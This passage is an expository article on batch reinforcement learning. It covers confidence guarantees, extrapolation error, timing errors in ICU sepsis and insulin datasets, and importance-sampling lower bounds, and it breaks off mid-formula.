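# Knowing that a learning method will work before deploying it: guarantees and evidence from batch reinforcement learning

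## What it takes to know that a learning method will work

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program receives a numerical reward after each decision and searches for the decision rule that collects the most reward over time. The program usually learns by trial and error. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, it learns instead from a fixed set of past decisions and outcomes, and nobody uses the resulting rule until the learning is over. This suits fields in which trial and error would injure people or waste a lot of money, but someone has to decide whether to adopt the new rule before anyone has seen it in action.

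Suppose a hospital gives insulin to patients in intensive care, using a written rule that sets the dose from the latest blood-sugar reading. Nurses mostly follow the rule but sometimes depart from it, and the hospital has several years of readings, doses and outcomes on file. An analyst runs a standard learning algorithm on these records and has a new dosing rule the same day. The hospital must then decide whether to switch. Brunskill (2019) described the difficulty in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning: someone who applies an existing method to a new problem may have no particular reason to be confident that it will work there.

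### Four claims behind the word "works"

When the analyst tells the hospital that the algorithm works, she could mean any of these:

1. The method worked on other problems.
2. The method's assumptions hold in this hospital.
3. The dosing rule that came out this time is good, meaning better for patients than the present one.
4. The hospital has grounds to know that the rule is good.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, and every step can fail.

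A good record elsewhere is some evidence that the code runs and the idea is sound, but it is weak evidence about these patients. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, warns that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another that staffs its wards or documents its care differently. Zhao also argues that decision rules transfer less well than ordinary predictions. A predictive model only has to stay accurate on the new hospital's patients, whereas a new dosing rule changes what happens to those patients and so has to stay accurate under conditions it creates, some of which may never have occurred in the old data.

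The algorithm in the example depends on three assumptions. The recorded dose must be the dose the patient got (Zhao notes that a health record may hold only the order). The files must contain whatever the nurses were reacting to when they departed from the written rule. And next year's ward must resemble the ward in the files. The statistical guarantees in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) also require this last condition, that the process generating patients, outcomes and rewards does not change. Where it does change, the guarantees are only approximate. Even if every assumption holds, the learned rule may be poor, because many theorems guarantee a good answer only with enough data, and a few hundred patients may not be enough.

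People most easily overlook the difference between a dosing rule being good and the hospital knowing that it is good. An analyst who chose between two rules by tossing a coin could pick the better one without knowing it was better. Thomas and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of safety. They call a policy safe if the data let them state, with a chosen level of confidence, that its performance reaches a chosen minimum, and they add that this describes their belief given the data, not a property of the policy itself. A bad policy can therefore count as safe for a while because of a misleading sample. An excellent one can fail to qualify because too few patients received the doses it recommends, and the hospital then cannot tell it from a bad one when it has to decide.

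### Policies, values and old data

The insulin example illustrates the standard terms. A *state* is the description of the patient at the moment of decision: blood sugar, weight, feeding and kidney function. An *action* is a dose. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, say one point for a reading in the target range and minus twenty for a dangerously low one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the recorded doses, here the written rule plus the nurses' departures from it. The *baseline* is the policy now in use, or the minimum performance required of a new policy.

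One patient's stay, written out as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The *value* of a policy is the average return it would obtain if the hospital used it. Three ingredients determine how likely a given trajectory is, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, set out:

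probability of a trajectory = P(first state) × the product, over all steps, of π(action | state) × T(next state | state, action)

The hospital chooses the policy π, but it neither chooses nor knows T, which describes how bodies respond to insulin. Nearly every difficulty with old data arises because the data show the effects of T only for the states and doses that the behaviour policy happened to produce.

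A "good" policy here is one that scores well on the reward, and even a perfect proof that a policy has a high value shows only that. The reward depends on human judgment. Someone at the hospital decided that a dangerous low is worth minus 20, and another committee might have chosen minus 200. Zhao points out that a policy can exploit whatever the reward omits and still be mathematically optimal, and gives length of stay as an example of a measure that can reward sending patients home too early.

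Many algorithms find a policy by estimating a *value function*, which gives the expected return from a particular state onwards. The best-known is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from giving dose a in state s and choosing the best doses afterwards. For each recorded step, it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state s′. If the reward was 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 20 and γ is 0.95, the target is 1 + 19 = 20, so an old estimate of 16 moves up. When the estimates settle, the policy is to give whichever dose has the highest Q. Patients have too many possible states for a table, so in practice a neural network supplies the estimates. Levine and colleagues note that common shortcuts in these network versions break the assumptions behind existing proofs that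 Q-learning converges, although it generally does converge with large networks. Even then, convergence doesn't guarantee that the policy chooses good doses.

The analyst can run Q-learning on a fixed set of records by filling the program's memory with the hospital's data and setting the number of new trials to zero. Levine and colleagues describe this approach and add that not all methods of this kind are effective. A policy can beat the nurses only by doing something they did not do, so the program has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. If a nurse gave 4 units and the new policy would have given 8, the file has no outcome for 8, but the network will still produce a score for it. Because Q-learning always takes the maximum, it favours doses whose scores are too high by mistake, and there are no new trials to correct these errors.

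*Off-policy evaluation* is the narrower task of estimating a new policy's value from data recorded under an old one. The usual method weights each trajectory by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the old one. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) says that earlier methods of this kind gave an estimate with no indication of how far to trust it. The paper introduced a lower bound that the true value exceeds with a stated confidence.

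How well any of this can work depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the new policy would produce. A large dataset can still have poor coverage. Zhao remarks that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state, and that a policy may recommend rare actions in those same states. The hospital might have forty thousand stays on file but only three patients with failing kidneys who received a high dose. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a theory paper that shares its main title with the tutorial, theoretical guarantees for value-based methods typically require good coverage and strong assumptions about the value function.

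### How much confidence a decision needs

In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues write that most reinforcement learning algorithms come without any guarantee that they will work properly with high confidence, and that this plays a major role in keeping them out of applications where a bad policy could be costly or even dangerous. They offer this claim as motivation, citing one marketing paper for the cost and one study of anaesthesia in volunteers for the danger, and they present no survey of firms or hospitals that decided against using the algorithms. The claim is plausible, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Eleven years later, Zhao still describes healthcare as having many learned policies but little evidence from interventions, although methods with guarantees had existed all that time. Zhao's review also describes obstacles that no confidence bound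 removes, such as disputed rewards, alert fatigue and clinicians who ignore the recommendation.

How sure the hospital needs to be depends on what it stands to win and lose. Suppose that, compared with keeping the present rule, a good new policy gains g and a bad one loses l, and let p be the probability that the new policy is good. Switching has an expected benefit of pg − (1 − p)l. This is positive when

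p > l / (g + l)

With g = 2 and l = 50, the threshold is 50/52, or about 96%. If the gain and the loss were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and weak evidence would be enough.

The same formula exists in the theory of medical decisions, although clinicians have not widely used it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and corresponds to g, while H is the net harm of treating a healthy one and corresponds to l. The paper also makes two amendments that apply to the hospital's choice. The first is that people may weigh harms and benefits differently. If the hospital gives double weight to harm done by its own change of rule, l becomes 100 and the threshold rises to about 98%. The second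 is that the same outcomes should not be counted in both the probability and the stakes. A committee would make this error if it lowered p because a failure would be terrible and then counted that failure again in l.

The threshold bears directly on a number that the user of a guaranteed method has to supply. Brunskill defines a safe batch algorithm as one that satisfies

Pr(value of the returned policy ≥ the chosen floor) ≥ 1 − δ

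where the user picks δ, the tolerated error rate. If the hospital needs 96% confidence, δ = 0.04 looks about right. It is too generous, because of what δ measures. It limits how often the whole procedure, from collecting data to running the algorithm, ends in the release of a bad policy. The hospital is asking something else: now that a policy has come out, how likely is it to be bad? The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues may also return no policy at all, and the rarer its releases, the larger the share of them that can be bad:

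P(bad | released) ≤ δ / P(released)

Suppose the algorithm releases a policy in one run out of five. With δ = 0.04, up to a fifth of the released policies could be bad. To keep that share below the break-even point of 3.8%, the hospital needs a δ of about 0.008. Thomas and colleagues used δ = 0.05 in their experiments, a common convention in statistics. If a good policy gains 2 and a bad one loses 50, that δ is too high even for an algorithm that releases a policy every time, since the expected result in the worst case is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. The true error rate may be far below δ, but the hospital cannot count on that beforehand.

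Running the algorithm repeatedly also raises the risk of adopting a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. A hospital that reruns the algorithm every month at δ = 0.01 accepts up to a 12% chance of adopting a bad policy during the year. To keep the yearly chance to at most 1%, it would have to set δ below 0.001, which would require more data before any policy passes.

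Bad policies range from slightly worse than the present rule to disastrous, but this analysis assigns them all the same loss, and δ does not distinguish between them. The value is also an average, so a policy can meet the required minimum while harming a small group of patients. A hospital worried about disastrous outcomes has to account for them in l or forbid certain doses outright.

### Trying the policy instead

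If a trial is cheap, its damage can be undone and someone is monitoring it, a small live test is arguably a better way to find out whether a learning method will work than any analysis of old data. Most of that analysis may then be unnecessary.

The hospital needs much less confidence to try the new policy than to adopt it outright. Suppose it tries the policy on a small group first, so that a bad policy does only 1% of the full damage, 0.5 instead of 50, before the staff notice and go back to the old rule. Suppose also that running the pilot adds a loss of 0.1 whether or not the policy is good. The pilot is then worth starting whenever p exceeds (0.5 + 0.1)/(2 + 0.5), which is 24%, compared with the 96% needed for outright adoption. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has the same structure for a single patient, with one threshold between withholding treatment and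 testing and another between testing and treating at once.

Live data are also better to learn from than recorded data. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately easy problem, in which a program learns to imitate correct decisions that someone has already labelled. If the program errs at a rate ε on the recorded states, the best available bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it makes more. If it can collect states under its own policy and get labels for them, the bound grows as Hε. For a stay with 30 doses and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 9 mistakes and 0.3 mistakes respectively, leaving aside a constant common to both.

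Thomas and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulation, using Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Returns were scaled from 0 to 1. With 200 trajectories and either of two approximate statistical tests, a single batch decision reached a return of about 0.6. A version that ran each approved policy and learned from the new data reached between 0.7 and 0.86. They attribute the gain to better policies generating data about better regions, which makes it possible to approve even better policies. This supports using live data, but not deploying policies without prior confidence, since every new policy had to pass a safety test on existing data before it ran.

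Some fields meet the conditions easily. An advertiser can change which advertisement a visitor sees and reverse the change the next day, and Thomas and colleagues mention that firms commonly retrain their policies for choosing advertisements daily. Levine and colleagues consider live learning quite feasible for robots that handle objects. Zhao accepts cautious online learning for low-cost health messages on a phone, but asks for prior evidence and close oversight when the action involves a drug or a device.

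In other fields one of the conditions fails, and the calculation no longer holds. Self-driving cars and intensive care don't meet the reversibility condition. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a half-trained policy, and think clinicians would find even a fully trained one hard to accept. Monitoring fails when the harm is rare. If a policy severely injures one patient in a thousand, a pilot with a hundred patients has about a 90% chance of showing no injuries, and it takes roughly three thousand patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Suppose the pilot described above missed a bad policy one time in five, and the hospital then adopted that policy for everyone. The confidence needed to start would rise from 24% to about 85%. Monitoring also fails when the outcome that matters comes late. Zhao observes that trials of phone-based health programmes often measure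 a short-term response, such as a change in behaviour, and leave open whether anyone's health improves in the long run. Policies that ration appointments or outreach calls can pass every test at the individual level, because one missed call is easy to make up for, and still do cumulative harm to people they repeatedly pass over.

The insulin rule falls in between. Blood sugar responds within hours and nurses measure it around the clock, so most errors would show quickly, but severely low blood sugar can injure the brain before the next reading. A closely supervised pilot might be defensible as the first step towards a proper clinical trial, but only once there are reasonable grounds from the old records to think that the new doses are not dangerous.

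## Experiments in which existing methods fail outside their assumptions

Unlike the hospital, a researcher with a simulator can train a policy on recorded data, run it thousands of times and measure the return it actually gets. She can also change one feature of the data and keep everything else the same. A simulator is therefore good for showing that a failure exists and what causes it, but it is a poor guide to how often the failure happens in real hospitals, because its designer decided how the patients respond and how the recorded clinicians behave.

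### Learning from another agent's data

Q-learning can run on old records because its update works on any recorded step, whoever chose the action. But the neural-network versions usually train on data they keep collecting with their own recent policies, with some random variation added. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested what happens when the data come from another agent and the learner can't collect more.

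The researchers used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint. One network estimates Q(s, a), and a second learns to output the action that the first scores highest, which replaces the maximum over actions in Q-learning. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The researchers trained one DDPG agent in the usual way, then trained a second only on data from the first.

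| Dataset | Source of the data | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of the first agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Much worse than the first agent, with highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The first agent's steps as it learns, with ordinary noise; both agents learn from them at the same time | Much worse than the first agent in every trial |
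| Imitation | 1 million steps from an agent that had finished training | Failed to learn, and its value estimates diverged |

Fujimoto and colleagues plotted the scores as learning curves over five random seeds, testing each agent every 5,000 steps on ten runs without noise.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative of the three. Both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data, which were good enough for the first agent to learn from. The agents started from different random weights, and only the first chose the actions. So neither a weak algorithm nor a poor dataset can explain the gap between them.

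Other researchers have found the same effect outside robot simulations. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduced it with a standard Q-learning network on Atari video games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) used Atari data from a single fixed policy, which is closer to the hospital's position, and found that the existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data. A hospital with that result would have done better to keep its existing dosing rule.

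### How errors about unseen actions grow

Fujimoto and colleagues called the cause *extrapolation error*. It arises when an update relies on the score of an action that appears rarely or never in the data. Their appendix gives an example that can be worked by hand, retold here with rooms. There are two rooms, left and right, and two actions, go left and go right. Going right from the left room earns 1 and leads to the right room. Everything else earns 0, and going right in the right room means walking into the wall. The best policy is to go back and forth between the rooms.

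Suppose the data contain each step of this best policy once, going right from the left room and going left from the right room. With γ = 0.9, the true value of going right from the left room is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and the true value of going left from the right room is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The data don't include going right in the right room, so the program estimates its value from the nearest recorded step, going right in the left room, and gets 5.26. This is higher than 4.74, so the learned policy moves to the right room, collects a reward of 1 on the way, and then pushes against the wall forever.

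In the paper this happens to an older method, which makes the mistake only when it finally chooses an action. Q-learning can do worse, because the guessed score goes back into the learning. Take the same two records and a network that gives "go right" a single score for both rooms:

1. All scores start at 0. The record from the left room gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and "go right" now scores 1 in both rooms.
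2. The next update on that record needs the highest score in the right room. That is now the 1 for going right, which nobody has tried there. The target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.
3. The following targets are 2.71, 3.44 and so on, up to a limit of 10.

The estimate ends at 10, the best possible policy is worth 5.26, and the learned policy gets 1. This is the mild case, in which the network copies the score exactly. If the copied score were 20% too high in the right room, each round would multiply the old estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the estimate would grow without limit, reaching about 574 after fifty rounds. Fujimoto and colleagues saw value estimates grow like this in the imitation experiment, where the second agent soon switched from the expert's actions to others that the network scored too highly.

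This can happen even when the errors average zero. Suppose five doses are all truly worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of the others. The highest of the five estimates is 12 unless all five are too low, so it averages 11.9. That excess enters the target for the previous step, where the program takes another maximum.

When an agent that acts for itself tries an overrated action, it receives a poor reward and lowers its estimate of that action's value. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such errors can even help this kind of agent by leading it to explore. In the concurrent experiment, only the first agent had its mistakes corrected this way. The second agent made different mistakes about different actions, and neither agent tested them. The Atari results in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* fit this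 explanation. The two networks tended to agree on the value of the action that the active agent would take, but agreed less on the alternatives. Across 57 games, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

Missing actions are the extreme case, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two related sources of error that remain when the action appears in the data. If only three patients with failing kidneys got a high dose and all three happened to do well, the program's estimate for that dose reflects their luck. And because a network trains mostly on common records, it can fit the rare ones badly even when there are enough of them.

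Two further experiments support this explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues built an algorithm called BCQ, which takes the maximum only over actions similar to those in the data. On the same datasets where DDPG had failed, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. When they loosened the restriction on the imitation data, letting BCQ move further from the recorded actions, its performance dropped and its value estimates became less stable. They also ran DDPG on two very small problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, with just 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour as data. DDPG learned both. Random behaviour covers a small problem well enough, so a method can learn from data it didn't collect, but it fails when the data leave out what the new policy would do.

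The problem can persist even when the value estimates are steady. In another test on the expert data, the researchers trained groups of four and ten networks and had the policy prefer actions on which the networks' outputs agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still hopped worse than BCQ's. An analyst who saw only the training curves might have thought this version was fine.

These results are old for this field, and batch algorithms now commonly guard against such failures by staying close to recorded actions or by scoring actions with few records pessimistically. These safeguards protect against gaps in the records, but not against records that are wrong about what the clinicians knew when they acted.

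### A treatment paired with its own result

Much of the medical work on batch reinforcement learning concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Clinicians treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. They take readings and change doses at irregular times, so researchers usually divide each stay into four-hour windows. This practice became standard with the AI Clinician, a 2018 treatment policy. Each window becomes one row of data, with average readings and total treatments.

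That layout suits ordinary prediction, because a model predicting at noon whether a patient will die later can use everything that happened between eight and noon, regardless of order. In reinforcement learning, the averages become the state and the drug becomes the action chosen in that state, even though the averages include readings that staff took after giving the drug. In *Off by a beat*, Tang and colleagues (2026) audited published sepsis studies and found this problem in about 80% of them.

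Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 52 at 08:30, dangerously low, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 09:00. The later readings in the same window are 70, 74 and 72, so the window's average is (52 + 70 + 74 + 72)/4 = 67, a reasonable pressure. The row therefore records that a patient with a pressure of 67 got a vasopressor, when the doctor was treating a patient with a pressure of 52.

In an invented example with 200 patients, 100 have low pressure at the start of the window, and doctors give 50 of them the drug. The drug works in 40, of whom 4 die later, and fails in 10, of whom 6 die. Of the 50 low-pressure patients who don't get the drug, 30 die. The other 100 patients have normal pressure throughout and get no drug, and 2 of them die.

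| Pressure used as the state | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low when the doctor decided | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Low on average over the window | 6 of 10 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Normal on average over the window | 4 of 40 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

The drug prevents two-thirds of the deaths among patients who need it, but this benefit does not appear in the window averages. Every patient the drug helped has moved to the "normal" row, where they are compared with people who were never very ill. Among treated patients, only those the drug didn't help remain in the "low" row. A program trained on these rows would estimate that the drug does nothing at low pressure and does harm at normal pressure, so it would withhold the drug from everyone.

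Testing that policy on held-out patients would not expose the mistake if the analyst had laid out their data in the same way. If the test set has the same proportions, the usual off-policy method reweights the untreated patients to represent everyone in their row. It therefore predicts deaths for 60% of the 60 patients in the "low" row and 2% of the 140 in the "normal" row, or about 39 in total. There were 42 deaths under the doctors, so the new policy looks like a modest improvement. If the hospital withheld the drug from all 200 patients, 62 would die: 60 with low pressure and 2 others. More test patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise, because their data would contain the same mistake that produced the policy. A doctor reading the rows might object that nobody starts a vasopressor at a normal pressure, but a standard score does not take this into account.

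The fix is to shift the treatments by one step. Sun and Tang (2025) do this in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* by building the state from readings up to the end of one window and defining the action as whatever staff did in the next. The state then contains nothing that happened after the decision, but it may miss something that happened just before it.

### Forcing irregular records onto a regular clock

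If the patient whose pressure was 52 at 08:30 had instead had a steady 71 from four to eight, the corrected layout would give 71 as the state for the nine o'clock decision. The 52 that prompted the drug would fall into the next average, the 67. The data would then show a good pressure that fell after the patient got a vasopressor, so the cause of the treatment would look like its effect.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, counted how often this reversal occurs in real records. They examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin and found each case in which a high reading preceded an increase in the dose, or a low reading preceded a reduction. After they cut the records into fixed windows with the corrected layout, over 70% of these pairs came out in reverse order, and the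 share rose with wider windows. This happened because nurses typically responded to a high reading within 14 minutes, so the reading and the dose change usually fell in the same window. If the windows start at an arbitrary moment, two events 14 minutes apart have a 1 − 14/60, or 77%, chance of sharing a one-hour window and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour window. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings and merged separate dose changes into one.

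Counting reversed pairs shows that the data are wrong, but not whether a policy trained on them would be worse. To find out, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for insulin-dosing algorithms. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, 18 for training and 6 each for validation and final testing. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect policy, which they had trained by trial and error, took the clinician's place and generated 10 million steps of data.

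They then prepared four versions of these data. The first kept the original decision times. The second was *interpolated*, so that a dose held for an hour became six ten-minute decisions. The third and fourth averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour windows. On each version they trained policies with three methods, 50 times per method. One method imitated the recorded clinician. The other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, were established batch methods with safeguards against unseen actions. They then ran the trained policies on the test patients and measured the real returns.

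Both batch methods clearly beat the simulated clinician when they had the original decision times. They did worse on interpolated data, worse again with two-hour windows and worst with four-hour windows. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and the largest loss was 60% relative to the original timing. Of the policies trained on resampled data, only implicit Q-learning on the interpolated version beat the clinician, and only modestly.

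An earlier version of the paper, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), gives more space to a second test, in which the program has to reach a goal on a small grid without stepping in lava. The program sees only part of the grid, and the time between its decisions again varies. In this test too, only programs trained on the original timing improved on the policy that generated the data. The grid doesn't involve physiology or insulin, so the damage from resampling can't be a quirk of the diabetes simulator.

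Frost and colleagues propose three mechanisms. The first is that averaging creates histories that never happened, with smoothed readings, doses nobody gave, and cause and effect reversed. The second is that a program can be wrong about when its next decision will come. A program trained on ten-minute decisions may choose a high dose that it would normally cut soon afterward, and if the next decision comes two hours later, the patient gets that dose for two hours. The third is that errors accumulate, since one mistake can lead to others. If a program has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each decision, its risk over two hours is 1% with a single decision and about 11% with twelve ten-minute decisions.

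The experiments separate these mechanisms only partly. Interpolated data contain no averages, so the first mechanism can't explain the loss there. The loss on interpolated data also appeared when the researchers ran the policies in a simulator with a decision every ten minutes, which matched the timing in those data. A timing mismatch is therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, and accumulated error is the best remaining candidate. This is still an inference, because no experiment varied the accumulation of errors by itself. All three mechanisms could contribute to the loss on averaged data, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

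Another limit of the comparison is that Frost and colleagues never ran a policy trained on four-hour windows in a simulated ward that made decisions every four hours. The simulator allowed a decision either every ten minutes or after a random interval that averaged 65 minutes. Some of the headline 60% may therefore come from using the policy on the wrong schedule and not from corrupted data. The test is arguably fair for an insulin infusion, which nurses adjust whenever they need to, but it would be less fair to a system meant to give advice at fixed hours.

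Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the recorded times and using them in the calculation, by treating the problem as a *semi-Markov decision process*. An ordinary update discounts the value of the next state by γ, however long the step took. In a semi-Markov decision process, the discount is γ raised to the power of the elapsed time. With γ = 0.99 per ten minutes, the update multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99 after a ten-minute decision and by 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 after a two-hour one. It also adds up the rewards for the whole time that the dose was running.

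Offline evaluation did not detect the damage in the averaged data. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to estimate the return under a given policy instead of under the best available action. With the original or interpolated data, its predictions were reasonably close to the policies' later returns. With averaged data, it predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times for policies that only matched the simulated clinician or did worse. As with the 200 invented patients, the evaluation and the policy both came from histories in which the wrong actions seemed to work. A hospital using this evaluation would have had a favourable estimate when it decided on a trial.

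The simulator can't show how common this problem is in practice. Its decision times were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, and its patients have only a few measured features. Frost and colleagues note that richer records might lose less from averaging. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had resampled their data to fixed intervals. Forty-five of the 50 had evaluated their policies only on historical records, where an error of this kind could go unnoticed. Like the audit of misaligned treatments, the review shows how many studies risked the error, but not how many of their policies were bad.

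### Time steps in real sepsis data

Sun and Tang studied the question of timing with data from real patients instead of a simulator. Of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies they list, ten had used only four-hour steps, and no one had compared different step lengths with everything else held equal. They divided 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and trained policies on each version of the data with a version of BCQ. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so a policy's score is roughly its estimated survival percentage. The clinicians' score was 94.09.

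They also scored each policy on all four versions of the test data, converting its doses to match each version's step length, so that a one-hour policy and an eight-hour policy were compared on the same data. They concluded that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The direction is the same in the diabetes simulator, where two-hour windows did less damage than four-hour ones.

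The differences are small, though, and the evidence for them is weak. On the four-hour test data, the policies trained with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps scored 94.87, 94.87, 94.92 and 94.37, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way. On the one-hour data, the one- and two-hour policies scored 95.8 and 96.3, compared with 93.3 for the eight-hour policy. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but Sun and Tang discount that result because so few patients supported it. Its *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients who would be as informative as the weighted ones, was 26, compared with about 47 for the one- and two-hour policies, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays.

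The ranking also depended on how BCQ estimated what clinicians would normally do. For the figures above, the policies were trained with estimates based on similar patients. When Sun and Tang used a neural network for these estimates during training instead, the four-hour policy scored highest on the eight-hour test data, at 97.1, and the two-hour policy scored lowest, at 91.7. They set the minimum effective sample sizes by hand and say that this may have skewed the results. They also report that the learned policies chose very different treatments from the clinicians, even where the scores were close.

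Nobody knows how many of these patients would have survived under any of the learned policies, so the study can show that the choice of time step changes the policy and its estimated value, but not which time step is best for patients. It also has no version with the original timing. All four versions are resampled, so by the reasoning of Frost and colleagues they could share the same bias. It is unknown whether their scores are inflated in the same way, because Sun and Tang relied mainly on importance weights, and Frost and colleagues tested only fitted Q-evaluation.

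## Theory: bounding the value of an untried policy from old data

The hospital can't go back and treat its past patients under the new dosing rule, but some of them happened to receive the doses that the rule would have given. An analyst can give those patients more weight and the others less, so that the weighted records resemble those of a ward that used the new rule. The weighted average of the patients' outcomes then estimates the rule's value, and statistical theory can bound how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true value.

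### Reweighting recorded trajectories

In the simplest case, each patient gets one dose, low or high. Nurses chose at random, giving the low dose to 80 of 100 patients, whose average return was 0.5, and the high dose to the other 20, whose average return was 0.7. The new policy would give the high dose 80% of the time. Each high-dose patient should therefore count 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each low-dose patient 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The weighted average is (80 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 20 × 4 × 0.7)/100 = 0.66. Calculating the new policy's return directly from the two averages gives the same answer, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66.

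This method is *importance sampling*, and it extends to any number of decisions. Write π for the new policy, β for the behaviour policy and R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ. The value of π is a sum over all possible trajectories, and multiplying and dividing each term by the same probability leaves the sum unchanged:

value of π = Σ P(τ | π) × R(τ) = Σ P(τ | β) × [P(τ | π) / P(τ | β)] × R(τ)

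The right-hand side is an average over trajectories from β, which are the ones the hospital has. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w. Both of its probabilities contain T, the unknown response of patients to insulin, but T is the same under either policy and cancels out:

w(τ) = the product, over all steps, of π(action | state) / β(action | state)

So the analyst doesn't need a model of the human body as long as she knows how likely each recorded dose was under each policy. The average of w × R is then *unbiased*, meaning that over many repeated datasets it centres on the true value.

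That result requires the behaviour policy to give some probability to every action the new policy might take. Thomas and colleagues show in their paper on off-policy evaluation that if this condition fails and returns run from 0 to 1, the estimate comes out too low, because trajectories that the behaviour policy can never produce are counted as though they had all scored 0. A lower bound on the new policy's value is still valid in this case.

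A mistake about β can make the estimate too high or too low. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that direct importance weighting needs known or logged action probabilities. A computer that randomises its choices can log these probabilities, but nurses do not record theirs. If the analyst estimates that nurses gave a certain dose 20% of the time and the real figure for such patients was 40%, the weight is twice what it should be. Five such decisions in one stay make it 32 times its correct value. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome, and reweighting cannot check whether they do. Finally, the analyst must not have picked the new policy because it scored well on the same records.

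Even when every condition holds, an unbiased estimate can be far from the truth most of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's doctoral dissertation (2015), evaluated a policy for navigating a small grid, using 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random. The new policy's true value was about 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average weighted return matched it to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3. An estimate from only a few trajectories would probably be near zero, and occasionally well above the highest possible return.

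### Three ways to compute a lower bound

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the weighted returns of n trajectories. The aim is to compute a number L from them such that

Pr(value of π ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ

A *concentration inequality* does this by limiting how far an average can be from the true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. The best known, Hoeffding's, subtracts M√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the sample average, where M is the largest value X could take. Thomas and colleagues applied it to 100,000 trajectories from a version of Mountain Car limited to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but M was over a billion. The resulting 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, which is correct but useless because the value being bounded lies between 0 and 1.

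*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that bounds of this kind depend on either the largest possible weight or the mean squared weight. The second type, named after Bernstein, is usually tighter. A standard Bernstein bound on the Mountain Car data was still −129,703 because the formula also includes the largest possible value, although the effect of that value shrinks faster as n grows.

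Thomas and colleagues removed it by replacing every X above a threshold c with c. Cutting off the top of a distribution can only lower its mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the original. With Y = min(X, c), and s for the standard deviation of the Y values, their bound is

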